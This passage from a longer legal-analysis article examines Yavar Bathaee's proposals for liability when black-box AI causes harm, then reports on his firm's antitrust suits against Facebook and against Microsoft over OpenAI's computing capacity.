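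An article in the JOLT Digest, from the same Harvard journal that published Bathaee's article, warns that oversight rules requiring checks nobody can reliably perform can turn people into a "liability sponge" for defective systems. The sliding scale still gives the bank a reason to hire such a person, because supervision brings back tests that are harder for investors to meet. Bathaee wanted courts to first ask how autonomous the AI was, but he gave no standard for telling real human review from nominal review.

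If nobody reviews the values, the bank has to justify them. Its best defence is the program's past accuracy, which Bathaee would let it cite, but that record can be misleading. A program trained on inflated appraisals like those in the Nomura case would learn to inflate values too, and it would look accurate if the bank tested it against similarly inflated appraisals. Testing it against sale prices would be a better check.

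Bathaee did not say whether unsupervised appraisal is dangerous enough for the stricter rule. His reference to interconnected markets suggests that it could be, since the losses on mortgage securities before 2008 spread far beyond the banks that sold them. Under that rule, the bank would have to pay no matter how careful it had been.

A simpler solution for this example may be for a court to decide that a number nobody formed a view about is not an opinion. Under Section 12(a)(2), a seller that makes a false statement of fact can already escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care, which is roughly the burden Bathaee wanted to place on the bank. Investors face a harder test only because courts classify valuations as opinions. The court would have to explain, however, why years of decisions on valuations do not apply.

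### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, share Bathaee's worry that laws requiring intent might shield the use of AI from liability. They would use objective standards, under which liability depends on conduct, whatever anyone was thinking. They explain that the programs are not the responsible actors, so the law has to regulate the people and companies that build and use them. Under a standard of reasonable care, the bank could not defend itself just by showing that it sincerely believed the program.

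Bathaee's scale already works much like this for unsupervised AI. He would keep intent tests for supervised AI because people's testimony and emails can show what they knew. That is defensible, since a manager who knowingly publishes false values is worse than a careless one, but it does not explain why the careless bank should pay nothing. The law could reserve heavier penalties for deliberate fraud and still make careless companies compensate investors.

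American defamation law already allows liability for negligence in some cases, depending on the subject of a false statement and whom it concerns. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law can therefore handle false statements by language models, because a court can look for human error in the design, or for a company that knew about a falsehood and kept publishing it. One of its examples is a libel case over a phone book that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The paper's argument does not rebut Bathaee's main complaint, which was about laws that require more than negligence.

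Even negligence can be hard to prove if nobody can tell what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which sometimes lets courts infer a defect from how a product failed. That resembles Bathaee's presumption against black boxes, but it depends on what the AI did, not on whether anyone understands how it works. Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence law to economic injuries when a model's behavior closely resembles serious wrongdoing by a person. Investors would need an extension like this because ordinary negligence law mostly covers physical injury and property damage. Even then, an ordinary error by an appraisal program would probably not qualify.

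## Bathaee Dunne and its lawsuits against technology companies

Bathaee was an associate at Sullivan & Cromwell when his article on black boxes appeared in 2018. By January 2020 he had left and was representing plaintiffs suing Facebook. Top Class Actions' *Facebook Class Action Alleges Brazen Monopoly Plot* lists him and Brian Dunne among five lawyers for the plaintiffs, all at Pierce Bainbridge Beck Price & Hecht. By 8 July both were at Bathaee Dunne, along with Edward Grauman in Austin, Texas, according to the list of counsel in an order in the same case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Reveal Chat Holdco, LLC v. Facebook, Inc* (2020).

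Bathaee had previously defended a bank, but at this firm he represented plaintiffs. The firm's best-documented cases are class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people with the same claim. A judge has to certify the class, which means deciding that the claims are similar enough to handle together. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs can sue only for themselves, which few people would do when a lawsuit costs millions and they could recover only a few hundred dollars.

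The firm also sues companies outside the technology industry. Law360's list of Bathaee's cases includes a December 2025 antitrust suit against the egg producer Cal-Maine Foods and a May 2026 product liability suit against Honda.

### The app developers' suit

Four app makers filed the first Facebook case on 16 January 2020. One of them, Reveal Chat, had started in 2011 as a dating site called LikeBright. According to Law Street Media's *Facebook Sued for Shutting Out Competition*, the site used people's Facebook data to improve its matches. Another plaintiff ran Lenddo, which scored borrowers' credit and verified their identities. Developers got Facebook data through APIs, interfaces that let one program request information from another. For example, an app could request a user's list of friends from Facebook.

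The developers alleged that they had brought Facebook activity and revenue in exchange for this access. According to *Class Action from App Developers Alleges Facebook 'Weaponizes Its Platform'*, they claimed that shortly before Facebook went public in 2012, its executives realised that outside developers were using the platform more inventively than Facebook was, and planned to shut them out. Whitfield, in *A deep dive into the antitrust claims against Facebook*, dates the alleged monopolisation from May 2010 to April 2015 and describes two markets, social data and social advertising.

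Claims for damages under federal antitrust law normally expire after four years, but the developers had sued more than four and a half years after April 2015. The judge granted Facebook's motion to dismiss in July 2020. The developers tried again and lost for good in April 2021. Law360's *Reveal Chat Holdco LLC et al v. Facebook, Inc* attributes the final defeat to the age of their claims and reports that the judge had once called the developers the "gnats" of the app world.

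### The advertisers' suit

By then Bathaee was leading another case about many of the same events. Advertisers had sued Facebook on 18 December 2020, and the court had combined their suit with one by Facebook users, *Klein v. Facebook*. On 18 March 2021 Judge Lucy Koh appointed Bathaee and Kristen Anderson, of the firm Scott+Scott, as interim class counsel for the advertisers. They would lead the advertisers' side until a judge decided whether to certify a class, while other firms represented the users.

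The advertisers alleged that they paid inflated prices because Facebook illegally protected its monopoly over social advertising. They included the owner of a hair salon, a pastor who promoted his church in Austin, and a woman who advertised free concerts at a low-income residential hotel. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, earned about 97% of its revenue from advertising in 2021.

Koh held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) that the advertisers had adequately alleged that Facebook had monopoly power. She dismissed their claims about what they called a "Copy, Acquire, Kill" strategy against competitors, again because they had sued too late, but let them revise those claims. She allowed their claims about a 2018 agreement between Facebook and Google to proceed.

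Six weeks later, Bathaee's firm and its partners filed a 212-page revision, the *First Amended Consolidated Advertiser Class Action Complaint* (2022). Their technical argument was that nobody could compete with Facebook because social advertising depends on AI models that use social data to learn which ads to show each user. A new social network has few users and therefore little data, so it cannot target ads as precisely, and advertisers have less reason to pay for them. The lawyers called this the "Data Targeting Barrier to Entry". In his 2018 article, Bathaee had also worried that new companies would be unable to enter AI markets, but because of the cost of regulation.

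The advertisers alleged that Facebook expelled outside apps from its platform by April 2015 and removed APIs that those apps depended on. They said Facebook then needed new sources of data, so it made special agreements with selected companies. Judge James Donato, who took over the case from Koh, listed Netflix, eBay and Foursquare among the alleged partners. The advertisers also alleged that Facebook had used an app called Onavo to spy on competitors.

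Facebook's agreement with Google, code-named Jedi Blue, dates from September 2018. At the time, many websites were adopting header bidding, a way of offering advertising space to several buyers at once, which threatened Google's advertising exchange. The advertisers alleged that Facebook stopped supporting header bidding. In return, Google allegedly helped Facebook recognise its own users on other websites and gave it twice as long to bid for the chance to show them ads. A court can understand an agreement between competitors to stay out of each other's markets without an engineer's explanation of why the extra time was valuable.

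The lawyers also accused Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives of planning the scheme, and argued that Facebook had no legitimate justification for removing the APIs. In Bathaee's article, a dominant software company's AI removes a feature that a competitor needs, and nobody can tell why. The advertisers had an easier task than a plaintiff would in that example, because they were accusing people who could testify and whose emails they could request.

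In a four-page order, *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2022), Donato, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, refused to dismiss the revised complaint. He accepted a "monopoly broth" theory, under which a court considers a company's practices together, even if some would be lawful on their own. One of the five alleged practices was that Facebook had combined AI models from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Donato did not discuss how the models worked or how combining them had affected competition.

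To get that far, the advertisers had promised not to base their monopolisation claims on anything Facebook did before the four-year limit, which Facebook put at December 2016. That excluded its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, as well as the removal of the APIs. The 20-plus pages of the complaint about that removal, the lawyers' most detailed account of Facebook's software, became largely background.

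The two sides then spent years on discovery. Law360's *Klein et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records fights in April 2023 over whether Netflix's chairman, Reed Hastings, had to testify about his time on Meta's board. In May 2024 the advertisers and users asked Donato to certify their classes. At a hearing that October, he called the users' theory of damages implausible but seemed open to the advertisers' request. In January 2025 Meta asked him to rule against the advertisers without a trial, arguing that they had only its profits to support their claim for damages.

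That argument succeeded in the users' case. Their economist had estimated that Facebook would have paid them $5 a month for their data if it had been honest about privacy. Donato refused to certify their class, excluded the estimate and, in September 2025, ended their case. The advertisers have an advantage because they paid Facebook, but they too have to show what the price would have been if Facebook had behaved lawfully.

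Their suit outlasted the users' case. PYMNTS's *Federal Court Sides With Meta, Tosses User Privacy Case* (2025) described it as still pending, with no decision on whether it could proceed as a class action. Law360's coverage up to June 2026 follows the users' appeal and lists no such decision, so Bathaee's role in the case was apparently still interim more than five years after his appointment.

### *Bryant v. Microsoft*

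On 13 October 2025, eleven people who had paid for ChatGPT Plus, the subscription version of OpenAI's chatbot, sued Microsoft but not OpenAI. Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) lists Bathaee first among the plaintiffs' lawyers. Unlike his scholarly articles, the complaint was written on behalf of clients, so it is not a reliable guide to his own views about the AI industry.

The alleged chain of events starts with computing power, or "compute", which a chatbot uses every time it answers a question. A company without enough compute has to serve fewer customers or give them a worse product. Early in OpenAI's history, Microsoft allegedly made it agree to buy compute only from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The subscribers call the agreement secretive, although Microsoft told shareholders in its 2024 annual report that it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

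Microsoft also sells Copilot, which competes with ChatGPT. The subscribers allege that when demand for ChatGPT soared, Microsoft restricted OpenAI's compute while it prepared its own products. They say that software developers, who pay for each token a model processes, then faced much higher prices, while subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee, got slower answers and waited longer for new features.

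Technical analysis matters more here than in the Facebook case because it connects the contract to the harm. In the complaint, the lawyers describe the transformer, the design behind models like ChatGPT, and explain why such models need so much compute. They use this explanation to argue that few companies could enter the market and force prices down. But it cannot show that Microsoft held compute back, or how much more OpenAI would have used.

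The lawyers rely on what happened in 2025. Early that year, China's DeepSeek entered the market and started a price war, yet OpenAI's prices allegedly remained 136 to 200 times those of its competitors. In June, Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google. The subscribers allege that OpenAI's token prices immediately fell by 80% and that it released better models and image features. Their lawyers call this a "natural experiment", meaning an event that changes one factor and lets observers see its effect without setting up a test.

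In a good natural experiment, little else changes at the same time, but OpenAI was also facing new competition from DeepSeek and may have found cheaper ways to run its models. The lawyers can answer that DeepSeek's arrival alone had not brought prices down, but companies do not always respond to a competitor at once. Data on how much compute OpenAI requested, received and used each month would be better evidence.

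A more serious weakness is that the plaintiffs did not pay the price that fell. Cara Zajac paid $20 for a month of ChatGPT Plus in March 2024, when Microsoft was allegedly restricting compute. Alice Eidson was still paying $20 in October 2025, months after Microsoft had relaxed the restriction. The subscribers therefore have to argue that they received too little for their money. If a fair price for the restricted service was $12 a month, for example, a subscriber overpaid by $8. But someone has to estimate the fair price, and Donato had rejected a similar estimate in the Facebook users' case.

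Another difficulty is that the subscribers claim to have overpaid until 1 February 2025, four months before the price fall, so the alleged experiment took place outside the period for which they want compensation. One plaintiff, Trenton Marsolek, has subscribed only since April 2025. He may have joined because the suit also asks the court to prevent future harm, alleging that Microsoft kept the power to restrict OpenAI's purchases again.

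Each subscriber's loss would be small, since someone who subscribed from February 2023 to January 2025 paid about $480 in total and any overcharge would be only part of that. Across millions of subscribers the sum could be very large, especially because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs also wanted Microsoft to sell or separate its generative AI business.

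### Microsoft's response

Microsoft filed two motions in December 2025. It called the suit devoid of fact and economic sense, according to *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2025). It also accused the subscribers of trying to avoid an arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms of use. Arbitration would have moved the dispute from court to a private decision-maker. The subscribers opposed both motions in January, according to *ChatGPT Users Say Microsoft Can't Duck Antitrust Suit* (Koenig, 2026).

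Microsoft's point about economic sense has some merit. The company used OpenAI's models in its own products and sold OpenAI its compute, so holding OpenAI back could have cost Microsoft money. The subscribers' theory works only if Microsoft expected higher prices, or extra time to develop Copilot, to bring in more than it would lose.

Judge P. Casey Pitts heard arguments on 9 April 2026. Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). Its reasons were that the subscribers had bought from OpenAI, which set its own prices, and that the agreement concerned cloud computing, while the alleged harm was in the market for consumer AI (TechRadar, *'A secret agreement'*). Bathaee's article had described how an opaque program can hide the link between a wrong and an injury. In this case,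 the uncertain link was a company's pricing decisions.

The two sides also disagreed about how to classify the agreement. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, but they usually examine the effects of a contract between a supplier and its customer. Microsoft and OpenAI competed over chatbots, but Microsoft also sold compute to OpenAI. The subscribers emphasised the competition, while a lawyer for Microsoft told Pitts that the agreement was clearly not automatically illegal.

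Microsoft argued for arbitration under equitable estoppel, a doctrine that can stop people from relying on a contract while avoiding its arbitration clause. Dunne replied that the subscribers had never agreed to arbitrate with Microsoft. Pitts saw some possible overlap between the agreements but said it was "unclear to me" why OpenAI's terms should matter.

Pitts later refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The word "trimmed" implies that part of the suit survived, but the subscribers lost their central claim. Pitts ruled only on the complaint, so the decision did not settle whether Microsoft had restricted OpenAI's compute.
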